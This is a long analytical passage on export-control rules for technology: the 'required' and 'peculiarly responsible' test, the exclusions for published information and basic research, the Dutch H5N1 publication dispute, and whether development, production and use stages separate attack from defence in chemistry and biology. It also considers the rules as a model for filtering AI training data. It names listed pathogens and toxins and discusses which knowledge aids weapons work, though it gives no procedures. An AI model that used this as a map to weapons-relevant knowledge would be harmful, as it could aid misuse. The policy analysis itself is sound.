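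## How closely information must be tied to a controlled item

Information about making or running a listed item needs a licence only if it is also closely tied to whatever led governments to list the item. For example, a factory that makes a controlled laser has instructions for soldering, cleaning glass and packing boxes. These all concern production, but governments have little reason to require a licence for them.

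For most items, the test is whether the information is "required". The Wassenaar Arrangement's glossary defines required technology as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". "Peculiarly" here is closer in meaning to "specially" than to "oddly". The American definition uses the same phrase and adds a worked example.

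### The 400 MHz example

The example in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) definition concerns an imaginary product X, which is on the control list only if it operates at 400 megahertz (MHz, or million cycles per second) or above. With production technologies A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at 399 MHz at most. With A, B, C, D and E together, it can make one that runs at 400 MHz or more. BIS concludes that D and E are required for product X and that A, B and C are not.

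The manufacturer in the example uses all five technologies to make X, but a company with only A, B and C could still make the slower, uncontrolled version, which runs at no more than 399 MHz. The test therefore compares the controlled product with one just below the threshold, much as BIS does with the civil and military aircraft switches, and identifies the information that accounts for the difference.

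Because the definition includes "exceeding" the controlled level, a technology F that raised the speed from 400 to 600 MHz would also be required. A technique that only made X cheaper presumably would not be, since it would not increase the speed. If governments raised the threshold to 500 MHz, and D and E could reach only 450, those two would no longer be required, even though the documents had not changed.

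Many list entries contain no such number. For these, BIS treats the dictionary meaning of the listed item as its controlled characteristic. Entry 9A610.a, for example, covers certain aircraft specially designed for military use. Any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" is "required", "regardless of significance". Even a trivial detail counts if it is found only in military aircraft. A method of building wings that every aircraft maker uses does not count, however much a military programme depends on it. The test measures how specific information is to the listed item, rather than how much it helps someone make one.

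BIS also uses "peculiarly responsible" in its definition of "specially designed", which mostly concerns hardware. Its example there involves entry 1A007, which covers equipment for setting off explosives electrically. Somebody could misuse a garage door opener's coded signal for this purpose, but that possibility is not enough for the opener to qualify, because its range and coding fall short of what such equipment normally needs. Equipment with the necessary properties does qualify, because those properties have a "direct and proximate causal relationship that is central or special" to the controlled function.

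### Necessary and required

The American rules give "necessary" and "required" different meanings. Technology is information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, whether or not the item is on the control list. "Required" describes the part of that technology that falls under a list entry.

Four commenters on the 2015 draft of the definitions asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to use "required" in both places, to match the wording the State Department was then proposing for its own rules. BIS refused because some technology is subject to its regulations without being on the control list. If it had agreed, technology that did not meet the "required" standard would no longer have been subject to the regulations.

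Product X shows the difference:

| Information | Status under the EAR |
|---|---|
| How many units of X the company sold last year | Not necessary for developing, producing or using X, so not technology |
| Technologies A, B and C | Necessary for making X but not required, so subject to the EAR but outside the technology entry for X |
| Technologies D and E | Required, so inside the technology entry for X |

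Technology that is subject to the regulations but matches no list entry is labelled EAR99. Companies can send it to most countries without a licence, but BIS can still stop them from sending it to an embargoed country or a barred recipient. A, B and C would be EAR99 unless they fell under another entry, for example because they were required for a different listed product.

### Required technology with harmless uses

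The definition adds that different products may share required technology, which is consistent with "peculiarly". D is required because it helps take product X past 400 MHz. The manufacturer may also find that D reduces defects in an uncontrolled 300 MHz product, but that does not change what D does for X.

D also stays controlled when the manufacturer uses it only for the slower product. Wassenaar's General Technology Note keeps required technology under control "even when applicable to any uncontrolled item", and Global Affairs Canada uses the same words. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Technology and Software Notes* refer instead to "a product controlled at a lower level". The American rule is older than the Wassenaar Arrangement. The same sentence appears in a Federal Register correction that reproduces the text as of 1 January 1994, when CoCom still existed.

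Without this rule, an exporter could label D as technology for a 300 MHz product and send it abroad freely, and the recipient could then use it to make the faster product X. Selling the 300 MHz product itself doesn't create this problem, because the buyer gets only a slow product.

Some of the burden falls on companies that make nothing dangerous. A firm that uses D only in slow products may need a licence to send D to its own factory abroad. The entry for X does not cover A, B and C, even when the recipient intends to use them to make X. BIS might still intervene because of that intention, but A, B and C would not become required technology.

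The release for the minimum information that a lawful customer needs does not cover D or E either. The American note excludes all development and production technology from that minimum, and it allows use technology only as far as safe and efficient use of the product requires. A company that buys X can therefore get its operating instructions under this provision, but not D or E, even if they would make repairs easier.

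### "Directly related" and "directly associated"

The American arms rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, use a different test. Apart from technical data that the State Department's munitions list names specifically, they cover data only if it is "directly related" to a defense article, meaning an item on that list. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in 2016 that information does not meet this standard merely because someone can use it with a weapon or because it relates in some way to how the weapon will eventually work.

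BIS gave the example of a component on its own list that goes into a military aircraft on the State Department's list. The aircraft needs the component to work, but technology required to produce the component stays under BIS's rules. Likewise, data directly related to producing a component on the State Department's list stays under that department's rules, even if the factory makes the component with machines that BIS regulates.

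BIS set out two tests, applied in order, for unclassified information that the munitions list does not name. If the information is required for an item subject to the EAR, the EAR applies. If it is not required for such an item but is directly related to a defense article, the arms rules apply. At the time, the State Department was planning to propose a definition of "directly related". In the meantime, exporters were to rely on the dictionary or industry meaning and ask the department if still in doubt.

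*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) uses two standards in one control list. It controls technology for the nuclear goods in Category 0 if the technology is "directly associated" with them, but controls technology for goods in Categories 1 to 9 only if it is "required" for them.

The Australia Group also uses "directly associated" in its own lists. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025) includes double-door autoclaves, which are steam sterilisers that staff load from inside a high-containment laboratory and empty from outside. An autoclave's manufacturer has drawings of the heater, the pressure gauge, the two doors and their seals. All these drawings are directly associated with the autoclave in the ordinary sense of the words. But if the heater and gauge are the same as in an ordinary steriliser, only the drawings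 specific to the pass-through design would be "required".

Category 0 of the European list is for nuclear items, so the Australia Group's items are in the other categories, where the test is "required". As written, the European Union's rules therefore control less information about the autoclave than the group's wording would allow. Officials may treat the two phrases similarly in practice. But "required" is harder to judge from a document alone, because it depends on what the information contributes to the features that put the item on the list, while "directly associated" depends on which item the document is about.

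### The definition BIS proposed and dropped

Companies often asked BIS what "peculiarly responsible" meant, because the regulations explained "required" with that phrase but did not define the phrase itself. In June 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a definition with a "catch and release" structure, which it had already adopted for "specially designed". The catch was very broad. For any item subject to the EAR, it took in everything used at any of the three stages, or in even one of the six activities that make up "use". Information could then escape through any of five releases:

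- the Commerce Department had decided otherwise in an official classification;
- the information was identical to information used with a product that was or had been in production, and that product was either EAR99 or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons;
- its developers knew that it would serve both listed products and products with those minimal controls;
- they developed it for general-purpose products, with no particular product in mind;
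- they knew that it would serve only products with those minimal controls.

There was a good case for the proposed definition. Under the existing wording, an exporter has to judge what causes a product to perform as it does, and competent engineers can disagree about whether C or D gets it past 400 MHz. The releases mostly depended on a product's history and what its developers knew, which a company could often establish from its records. Exporters already used the same structure for hardware. BIS also argued that companies benefit from reading unclear terms loosely, because they apply for fewer licences than their competitors and so gain business. The State Department proposed a matching definition on the same day, and both agencies hoped this would create a clear line between their rules.

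BIS specifically asked the public whether the definition worked. Two commenters supported it but wanted changes. Twelve others objected that it was confusing and dramatically expanded control. Applying the proposed text literally to product X bears them out:

| Information | Existing definition | 2015 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, already used in an EAR99 product that runs at 399 MHz | Not required | Not required, because a release applies |
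| A, B and C, developed only for X, with no slower version ever made | Not required | Required |
| D and E, used only for X | Required | Required |
| D, also used unchanged in an EAR99 product already in production | Required | Not required, because a release applies |

The second row shows the expansion. A company that went straight to the fast product could have found nearly all its production knowledge controlled, including the most ordinary parts. BIS also meant to keep the 400 MHz example, in which A, B and C are not required, so the proposal was inconsistent in this case. BIS's summary added to the confusion by leaving out the release for information developed to serve both kinds of product.

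The commenters' complaint about expansion was fair, but in the last row the proposal would have controlled less than the existing rule. It would have left D uncontrolled because a harmless product already used it, whereas the General Technology Note keeps required technology under control even then.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed with the objectors and dropped the definition in 2016. It changed the 400 MHz example instead. BIS had described D and E only as "required", but now describes them as "peculiarly responsible for making the controlled product" and therefore required. BIS thought this defined the phrase without widening control. The change clarifies the phrase only a little, because exporters still have to judge causes for themselves and most products are less clear-cut than X.

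BIS was still probably right to drop the proposal. A test based on causes is hard to apply, but under the proposal two companies with identical information could have reached different answers because one had once sold a slower product. That past sale has little bearing on what a recipient could do with the information.

### General laboratory knowledge

The test is harder to apply to biology because entry 1C351 lists pathogens by name rather than by performance. Entry 1E001 controls the technology for developing or producing them. If the dictionary approach that BIS uses for military aircraft also applies here, the controlled characteristic of the anthrax bacterium is its identity. Information is then "required" if it is peculiar to producing this organism as opposed to unlisted ones.

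A general description of how to grow bacteria, covering sterile technique, nutrient broth and incubators, does not meet this standard. Anyone producing a listed bacterium needs this knowledge, but so do microbiology students and companies that make yoghurt cultures, so it corresponds to A, B and C. This is true whether the description is published or comes from a company's confidential training manual. Instructions adapted to the particular needs of a listed organism correspond to D and E.

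A protocol written for a harmless relative of a listed bacterium, and equally effective for both, is an intermediate case. If the exporter compares the two organisms, the protocol is not "required", because nothing in it accounts for the difference between them. A licensing officer could reply that a pathogen has no version just below a control threshold, as the 399 MHz product is, so producing the organism at all achieves the controlled characteristic, and any information that enables its production is responsible for that. The military aircraft example supports comparing the organisms, but BIS's examples in these definitions concern electronics and aircraft, so they do not settle how to treat organisms.

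Whether a document is controlled can also depend more on how the rule words the required tie than on what the document contains. A document that mentions anthrax throughout but explains only general technique might count as "directly associated" with the pathogen, although nothing in it is "required".

The "required" test therefore leaves most general scientific and engineering skill uncontrolled, even when nobody could make the listed item without it. Requiring a license for all necessary knowledge would cover much of ordinary manufacturing and laboratory work, and many countries of concern already have that knowledge. Bucy's task force had similarly reasoned that if a buyer already has the rest of a production line, withholding the one special machine, which it called "keystone" equipment, is enough.

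This reasoning is weaker when the recipient lacks the ordinary skills. A beginner cannot use D and E without mastering A, B and C, and those three may be the main obstacle. A hazard filter meant to stop beginners would therefore miss much of what they need if it removed only required technology.

The test also does little where general technique is sufficient and only the starting culture distinguishes the dangerous product. On the comparison reading, none of the information is then "required", and the only remaining control is on the culture itself, under 1C351.

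## Why published information and basic research are left out

Governments exempt from export controls information that is already public, the results of basic research, and much of what appears in patents and university courses. A document that falls under one of these exemptions needs no export licence, even if it explains how to produce a listed item and contains knowledge peculiar to that item. The exemptions cover development, production and use, so a published production method is exempt just as a published operating manual is.

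### The wording of the international lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement's General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The Australia Group applies the same exclusions, with matching definitions, to its controls on technology for pathogens and biological equipment. The European Commission has put the exclusions into binding EU law, although its separate note on nuclear technology omits the one for patent applications.

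Technology is in the public domain if somebody has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction, so a textbook qualifies even though readers may not reprint it.

Basic scientific research is experimental or theoretical work done "principally to acquire new knowledge" of fundamental principles or observable facts, and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". This test depends on why the researchers did the work, while the control lists otherwise sort knowledge by item and stage. A reader often can't tell the researchers' purpose from the results, and they may have had more than one.

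The American rules have similar exclusions but draw some of them differently:

| Subject | Wassenaar and Australia Group | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Published information | Available without restrictions on passing it on | The same, plus manuscripts that authors submit for open publication |
| Research | Basic research, defined by its aim | Fundamental research, defined by freedom and intention to publish |
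| Patents | The minimum information for an application | Patents and open applications at any patent office, and certain other patent information |
| Teaching | No separate exclusion | Courses in an academic institution's catalogue and their teaching laboratories |

### How the American exclusions work

Information in the right-hand column is not subject to the EAR, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS can keep even EAR99 technology from an embargoed country, but it cannot do the same with a published article. It separately restricts what Americans may do to help certain countries build missiles or chemical and biological weapons, whatever information they use.

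Information can become published through a subscription open to anyone, a public library, an open conference or a public website. University libraries count as public. A manuscript counts as published once its author submits it to a journal intending it to become public, although only editors and reviewers can read it at that point.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) simplified this definition in 2016 without meaning to change its scope. One commenter pointed out that releasing unclassified technology subject to the EAR would apparently free it from the EAR. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the rule did not say how long the material had to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS nevertheless confirmed that technology published in the ways the rule describes is not subject to the EAR. A company may therefore need a licence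 to e-mail a production drawing to an engineer abroad, but not to post it publicly online. BIS said that other laws deal with people who post documents belonging to someone else.

As of August 2026, the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists two exceptions to the rule. One concerns encryption software. The other covers files posted online, ready to load into a computer-controlled machine tool or a 3D printer, for producing certain firearms or their frames or receivers. This second exception is tied to the production stage, but it applies only to files that a machine can use directly. A written explanation of how to make the same part, posted on the same website, would still count as published.

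The exclusion for fundamental research goes back to a presidential directive of 1985. BIS's 2015 draft repeated the directive's definition, which mentioned basic and applied research, and added definitions of those two terms. Thirteen commenters generally preferred something simpler, and seven wanted to keep the directive's wording. The final version covers research in science, engineering or mathematics if scientists ordinarily publish and share the results widely, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. An engineer's work towards a practical goal can therefore be fundamental research under the American definition even if it does not count as basic research under Wassenaar's definition.

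The exclusion applies only if the researchers are free to publish. A sponsor may check a paper for the sponsor's confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. If the researchers or their university decide to keep the results secret, the results become subject to the EAR until those restrictions end.

The exclusion for fundamental research covers only the results of the research. Confidential technology that a company lends to a laboratory remains subject to the rules, and so do physical products. Two commenters asked BIS to exempt products that come out of fundamental research, but it refused because the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. A virologist can therefore publish a paper about a listed virus freely and still need a licence to send a sample to a colleague abroad.

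For teaching, the 2015 draft would have protected only "general" principles "commonly taught in schools". Twenty-seven commenters objected that this could bring advanced or novel courses under control, and BIS restored the old wording. The exemption now depends on the setting. A foreign student can learn to run a controlled machine tool in a catalogue course without a licence, even when the same lesson from a technician in the machine shop would require one.

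Patents are a simpler case because a patent office publishes them. The American exclusion does not cover an invention under a secrecy order, which the government uses to keep a patent application from becoming public.

### Encryption code in books and on disks

Encryption source code is the human-readable text of a program that scrambles data. According to a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security rules, a printed book containing such code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form, such as on a computer diskette or CD-ROM, is.

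The rule dates from the 1990s, when the United States treated most encryption software as a munition. In 1994 the State Department told Philip Karn, an engineer, that he could export the book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing source code from the book. Karn sued, as did other programmers and academics, partly on free-speech grounds. When the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls at the end of 1996, it kept the distinction between printed and electronic code. The government argued that it controlled the software for what it did on a computer, not for what a reader could learn from it.

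Later changes have removed much of the practical effect of the difference between book and disk. Under the current rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publicly available encryption source code is outside the EAR even in electronic form. If the code uses "non-standard cryptography", the person publishing it must e-mail the government its internet address. The BIS rule *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) also removed from the EAR some public encryption programs in object code, the compiled form that computers run. The difference now matters mainly for code that does not meet these conditions. According to BIS, posting such code on the internet can be an export unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfers.

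The encryption and firearms exceptions both single out information that a machine can execute, on the theory that a reader who has only a description must still do some work to use it. That theory was never strong for printed code, which anyone could type in or scan.

### The H5N1 paper

The hardest test of the exclusions came from influenza research. In 2011 two teams submitted papers to *Nature* and *Science* on whether the H5N1 bird flu virus could become able to spread through the air among mammals. The virus rarely passes between people, but about 60 per cent of those who caught it died. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team, at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo, and Ron Fouchier led the other, at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam. The papers started a public argument about whether the journals should print them and whether anyone should have done the work.

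Charatsis recounts in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process* that the American government handled the matter without export controls. It consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside advisers, which first recommended leaving out details that could help someone misuse the results. In February 2012 experts convened by the World Health Organization urged full publication and said that redaction would not work. At the end of March the board changed its mind. It supported full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper and, by 12 votes to 6, publication of Fouchier's after some clarifications.

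But the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence. In April the infectious disease news service CIDRAP reported that the rules had so far kept him from sending his revised manuscript to *Science* (*Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*). The American advisers had been reviewing the original version since the previous autumn, so some of the information the licence was meant to control had already left the country.

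A Dutch official said a detailed analysis had convinced the government that the basic research exclusion did not apply. Fouchier replied, "We simply will never apply for an export permit on a scientific manuscript" (CIDRAP, *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*). He might have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without a permit, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest on 24 April and received the permit three days later, without conditions. *Science* published the paper in June.

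Fouchier then went to court over whether the government could require a licence at all. Both sides accepted that H5N1 was on the EU's list and that entry 1E001 covered technology for it, but they disagreed about the exclusions.

Fouchier argued that his work was basic research because it aimed to discover the genetic principles that govern airborne transmission. The Dutch foreign ministry conceded that the overall objective might be fundamental, but said that the experiments in each phase had practical objectives. It also argued that the papers contained information that could help someone develop, produce and use the virus as a weapon.

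In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the ministry. It held that showing how a strain could adapt to spread among mammals was a practical goal. It also said courts should read the exclusions narrowly, because the EU regulation's main purpose was to prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

Under the ministry's reasoning, the exclusion would cover very little. Most laboratory experiments try to make something happen, so almost any project has a practical objective if one looks at a single phase. The definition depends on what the work is "primarily" directed towards, which seems to refer to the project as a whole. The paper could also be basic research even if it contained production technology, because the exclusion only matters for information that the list would otherwise control. The court's better argument was for reading the exclusion narrowly, which at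 least gave a reason to resolve doubtful cases in favour of control.

Fouchier also argued that the paper was in the public domain because he had relied on methods and findings already in the scientific literature. The ministry answered that known methods can still lead to new results, and that the journal's acceptance of the paper showed that his results were new. The court agreed, saying that his team's steps and choices had produced entirely new outcomes. This part of the ruling is more convincing, because a new combination of published facts does not become public until someone publishes it.

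The court accepted that licensing delays could harm science but gave more weight to preventing proliferation. It dismissed as hypothetical Fouchier's claim that no other EU country would have required a licence.

In July 2015 the appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling without deciding whether the exclusions applied. Fouchier already had an unconditional licence, so winning could not have improved his position. He had suffered no damage apart from legal fees, and the court would not give a ruling merely because it might matter in future cases. It concluded that the authorities should not have accepted his original administrative appeal and that the district court should not have heard the case.

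The Dutch government got the application it had demanded, but the only judgment that supported its interpretation no longer stands. Arms Control Law reports that the government considered its approach vindicated, which is too generous a reading.

The case also showed how poorly a licence fits a publication. Officials normally consider a named recipient and a stated purpose. Here they treated Fouchier as the exporter, because an author can withdraw a paper, and gave publication in an American journal as the end use, although the readers could be anywhere. Charatsis notes that if a journal's editor and reviewers worked in several countries outside the EU, one paper might need several licences, and it is unclear whether the author or the editor would be responsible for them. The European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists alone published about 100 papers a year with information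 on listed pathogens. In CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, Fouchier spoke of hundreds for the EU as a whole.

A similar paper could cause the same dispute today. Highly pathogenic bird flu is still on the Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), and the EU's 2025 list keeps the same definition of basic scientific research. In 2021 EU officials advised universities and other research bodies to set up internal compliance programmes for dual-use work. This guidance is not binding, so it could not change the definition or settle the question the Dutch courts left open.

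Fouchier would have had a much easier case under the current American wording, because submitting an unclassified manuscript to a journal for open publication counts as publishing it. He would not have needed to show that his work was basic research. The European definition covers only information that has already been made available, which excludes a manuscript under review.

### Reasons for the exclusions, and objections

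The most practical reason for not controlling public information is that doing so achieves little. If a licensing officer stops an exporter from sending a journal article abroad, the recipient can still find it in a library. This reasoning is convincing for information that has been public for years, but it does not apply just before publication, when the government can still keep the information from spreading. Fouchier's revised paper was at that stage when the Dutch authorities intervened.

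The argument for exempting new results from controls has to rest on the value of open science. Researchers depend on one another's findings, and the experts at the World Health Organization's meeting thought that the H5N1 papers could improve disease surveillance and help with vaccines. Charatsis observes that the basic research exclusion also spares officials a large number of unnecessary applications.

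Free speech is another reason, and it applies most strongly to publishing and teaching. Someone who must get a licence before publishing an article needs the government's permission to speak, which is why Fouchier called the Dutch demand censorship. The exclusions don't cover a confidential transfer of drawings between two companies, which raises this concern much less.

Critics can object that the rules are most lenient about the widest distribution, which is the loophole the commenter complained about. This may not matter much for industrial technology, because companies have their own reasons to keep valuable methods secret, and Bucy's task force ranked commercial literature among the least effective ways of transferring technology. Scientists, however, gain recognition by publishing, and other laboratories expect enough detail to repeat the work. The exclusions are therefore riskier in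 biology than in the engineering industries that the task force studied.

Basic research is also hard to distinguish from applied research. Charatsis cites a study by Jane Calvert and Ben Martin, who interviewed 49 scientists and policy-makers about the term "basic research". One asked how a visitor to a laboratory could tell whether the people there were doing basic or applied research. Another thought that a private company's sequencing of the human genome would have been basic research if a university had done it without seeking profit. Companies also publish papers, and researchers adjust a project's stated aims to suit its funder.

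The American definition avoids most of this trouble because it depends only on whether the researchers are free to publish and intend to. It doesn't consider how dangerous the results are, so the United States has to deal with that by other means, such as classifying information or attaching conditions to research money. In October 2014, for instance, the government halted federal funding for selected experiments that could make pathogens more transmissible or deadly, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily.

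### What the exclusions would do to a hazard filter

Most of the text used to train AI models comes from public sources such as websites, books, journal articles, patents and openly available code. Nearly all of this public text counts as published information under the export rules. A hazard filter that copied the rules in full, including their exclusion for published information, would therefore remove very little.

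The filter would not remove a journal article with instructions for producing a listed toxin, because anyone can read it in a library. This is true even though the article meets both tests that normally lead to control: it concerns production, and some of its content is peculiar to that toxin. The filter would still remove classified documents, firearm files ready to load into a machine, some encryption software, and confidential material such as proprietary manuals or a customer's internal records. Little of this is text that developers worry about when they try to keep a model from learning about biological weapons.

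For the stages to be useful, an AI developer would have to adopt them without the exclusion for published information. The justification would be that leaving a text out of training does not stop people from reading it. Licensing officers have little experience sorting published literature into development, production and use, because export law exempts it from the start. The H5N1 dispute came close to being such a case, but the paper was still unpublished, and the two sides argued mainly about whether it was basic research and whether its contents were already public.

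## Whether the line separates attack from defence in chemistry and biology

An AI developer who adopted the stages without the exclusion for published information would be assuming that attackers mostly need development and production technology and that defenders mostly do not. Chemistry and biology are good fields for testing this assumption because the control lists cover disease agents and the machines that grow and spread them, as well as the masks, detectors and medical products that protect people.

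### Which stages governments control

The Australia Group's *Common Control Lists* are five documents, covering chemical weapons precursors, chemical equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens and toxins, and plant pathogens. The rule on biological knowledge is in the biological equipment list, where the Australia Group asks its members to control technology directly associated with any listed pathogen, toxin or machine, "to the extent permitted by national legislation". As written, the rule treats development, production and use alike.

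The United States is more selective. In August 2026 the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* divided knowledge about these items as follows:

| Items | Development and production | Use | Disposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens, toxins and their genetic elements (1C351, 1C353, 1C354) | 1E001 | No entry | 1E351 |
| Chemical weapons precursors (1C350) | 1E001, with 1E350 for the plants that make them | No separate entry | 1E351 |
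| Vaccines, medical products and test kits (1C991) | Left out of 1E001 | No entry | No entry |
| Chemical and biological equipment, including gas monitors (2B350 to 2B352) | 2E001 and 2E002 | 2E301 | No entry |
| Civilian masks, suits and detectors (1A004) | 1E001 | No entry | No entry |
| Military protective and detection equipment (1A607) | 1E607 | 1E607, which names each activity | No entry |

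BIS guidance on biological research lists five main technology entries, including 1E001 and 1E351, for researchers to check before they share information with foreign colleagues.

The technology entries refer to goods by code, so adding an agent to the goods list also controls the knowledge of how to make it. These references have to be corrected when the codes change. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) explains that when BIS gave neosaxitoxin its own paragraph, ricin and saxitoxin moved down the list, and BIS had to correct the references to them in 1E001 and 1E351. Ricin and saxitoxin have a stricter licence requirement than the rest of 1C351, and so does the technology for making or disposing of them.

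Two of the chemical entries depart from the usual pattern. Entry 1E350 names no stage and covers technology for facilities "designed or intended" to produce precursors, so an exporter cannot avoid the entry by describing a plant's manuals as operating instructions. Entry 1E355 covers only production technology for four toxic chemicals, including phosgene, which industry also uses. Its main licence requirement applies only to countries outside the Chemical Weapons Convention, with exceptions for Israel and Taiwan.

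### What "use" could mean for an organism

The American list has no entry for "use" technology for pathogens or toxins. This omission probably changes little in practice, because the six activities that define "use" fit organisms poorly. A bacterium cannot be installed or overhauled. Microbiologists do talk of maintaining a culture, but the definition explains maintenance as checking, and keeping a culture alive for long means letting it multiply, which looks more like production. Infecting a laboratory animal is use in the ordinary sense, but it is none of the six activities. For the same reasons, the Australia Group's control on "use" technology for organisms covers little.

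Instructions for running a sprayer are "use" technology for the sprayer, whatever it sprays, because "use" does not mean use as a weapon. If somebody has modified an organism for military purposes, the State Department's arms rules may cover both the organism and the data directly related to it. But a plan for an attack, including its place and time, may contain no development, production or use technology.

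A filter that keeps every document outside development, production and use would keep a hospital's treatment guideline, but it might also keep much of an attacker's plan. Falling outside these categories shows only that a document does not help anyone make or run a listed item.

### Disposal

Entry 1E351 covers technology for disposing of listed pathogens, toxins, genetic elements and precursors. Disposal does not count as development, production or use, so BIS controls this technology only because 1E351 specifically covers it.

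The origin of this control is unclear. According to the Federal Register, the Australia Group controls the items under 1E351 multilaterally, with the same exception as for pathogens. Yet the group's biological equipment list, which contains its rule on technology for pathogens, does not mention disposal. BIS may be relying on another of the group's lists or on an older text, or it may regard disposal as closely enough associated with the agent to be covered.

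The entry gives no reason for this either. One plausible reason is that a weapons programme produces dangerous waste, and knowing how to dispose of it helps the staff work safely and conceal what they have made. But destroying an agent is also about as defensive as any activity on the list, since public health laboratories have to destroy old cultures and teams that clear abandoned chemical stocks have to destroy the chemicals.

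1E351 probably has little effect in biology, because it follows the General Technology Note and so covers only "required" technology. Laboratories everywhere sterilise waste with steam, and general instructions for doing so are not specific to a listed organism. The entry probably matters more in chemistry, where a safe method of destruction can depend on the compound.

### What clinicians and health agencies can keep

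Most of what doctors and nurses need to know has nothing to do with making an agent. A guideline for treating anthrax explains how to recognise the illness, which tests to order and which drugs to give. None of that is needed to develop or produce the bacterium, so 1E001 does not cover it.

Disease surveillance, the work of finding and counting cases, also falls mostly outside the controls. Entry 1C351 controls a pathogen when it is an "isolated live culture", and a toxin when it has been isolated or extracted. A swab from a patient is neither, so a laboratory that tests swabs for a virus's genes without growing the virus is not producing a listed item, and its protocol is not production technology for one.

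Some laboratories have to grow the organism to confirm a diagnosis or to find out which drugs still work against it. Growing it creates an isolated live culture, which 1C351 lists. Instructions specific to growing that organism therefore look like production technology, although the laboratory's purpose is to treat patients. Someone who wanted to make a weapon could learn from the same instructions.

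Genome sequences are harder to classify. Entry 1C353 controls genetic elements, which are physical material, and a sequence stored on a computer is information about them. But the Australia Group also controls machines that make DNA, along with software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. An unpublished sequence of a listed virus might therefore count as technology for producing an item in 1C353. Health agencies avoid this problem under export law by publishing their sequences, but it would return with a filter that ignored whether a sequence had been published.

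The American list has no entry covering "use" technology for the masks, suits and detectors in 1A004, which benefits people who wear or carry civilian protective equipment. A fire service, for example, can send its training manual for a civilian gas mask abroad without considering what "use" means.

### Vaccines and reference samples

Vaccines are among the most lightly controlled items on the list. They fall under entry 1C991 instead of 1C351, and 1C991 controls them only for anti-terrorism reasons. Entry 1E001 excludes technology for anything in 1C991, so if a company could make a vaccine without handling a listed agent or its genes, the production records would fall outside 1E001.

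Many vaccines, however, consist of a killed or weakened organism, or of a toxin made harmless. The vaccine maker has to produce the organism or toxin first. Any technology peculiar to producing it is production technology for an item in 1C351, and it stays controlled when the vaccine maker uses it for a vaccine, just as technology D stayed controlled when the manufacturer used it for a harmless 300 MHz product.

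Export controls can still apply to newer vaccines that carry only a gene or two from a virus. Entry 1C353 covers genetic elements that code for any gene specific to a listed virus, so instructions for making that gene could come under 1E001 even though nobody grows the virus.

The controls are also stricter at the earliest stage of a new vaccine, when researchers may most need to share methods. For the purposes of 1C991, a vaccine is a product that American regulators have approved for sale or for clinical trials. A weakened strain that a laboratory is still testing in animals does not yet meet that definition, and 1C351 controls listed organisms even when weakened. The same vial can therefore move from the stricter entry, 1C351, to the lighter one, 1C991, on the day a regulator allows a trial.

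Reference samples raise a similar difficulty. A laboratory that tests for a disease needs a sample known to contain the agent, or part of it, to check that the test works. 1C353 covers even killed organisms if somebody can recover their genetic material. It counts the material as recoverable when the laboratory prepared the sample to make nucleic acids easier to detect or identify, which is the purpose of a reference sample for a genetic test. Any gene specific to a listed virus is enough for control, but a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus must also be a significant hazard or be able to make an organism more harmful.

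The lighter treatment of diagnostic kits does not solve this, because 1C991 lists only kits that contain toxins. The entry does not mention kits that contain a killed virus.

### Exemptions by product

Governments have noticed some of these problems and have usually responded by exempting a product rather than a stage. The Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarifications to the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) describes one such exemption for test kits with small amounts of listed chemicals. To qualify, a kit had to contain no more than 300 grams of any one chemical and be developed, packaged and marketed for diagnostic, analytical or public health purposes. The current rules for chemical kits keep the 300-gram limit, and the definition of biological kits in 1C991 also depends on packaging and marketing. A toxin that falls under 1C991 in a kit falls under 1C351 when shipped in bulk.

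Other exemptions are narrower still. Entry 1C351 leaves out most strains of *Clostridium perfringens*, a cause of food poisoning, because food laboratories may use them as reference cultures. The Australia Group controls sealed isolators but exempts those specially designed for nursing or moving infected patients, and it has since clarified that exemption, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023).

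The United States also has a general concession for equipment designed for medical treatment, which can contain many listed components and still count as EAR99. The concession does not extend to components that the government controls for chemical and biological weapons reasons.

All these exemptions depend on what a product is for, or on how it was designed, packaged or approved. Governments would have had less need to write them if the division into development, production and use had already protected defenders. However, most of the exemptions concern goods, and the division applies only to information.

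### Protective equipment

The division works worst for people who design and make protective equipment. Entry 1A004 covers gas masks, filter canisters, protective suits and detection systems for chemical, biological and radioactive agents, and 1E001 controls the technology for developing and producing them. 1E001 also covers instructions for producing a listed pathogen, so an engineer's drawings for a better mask filter fall under the same entry.

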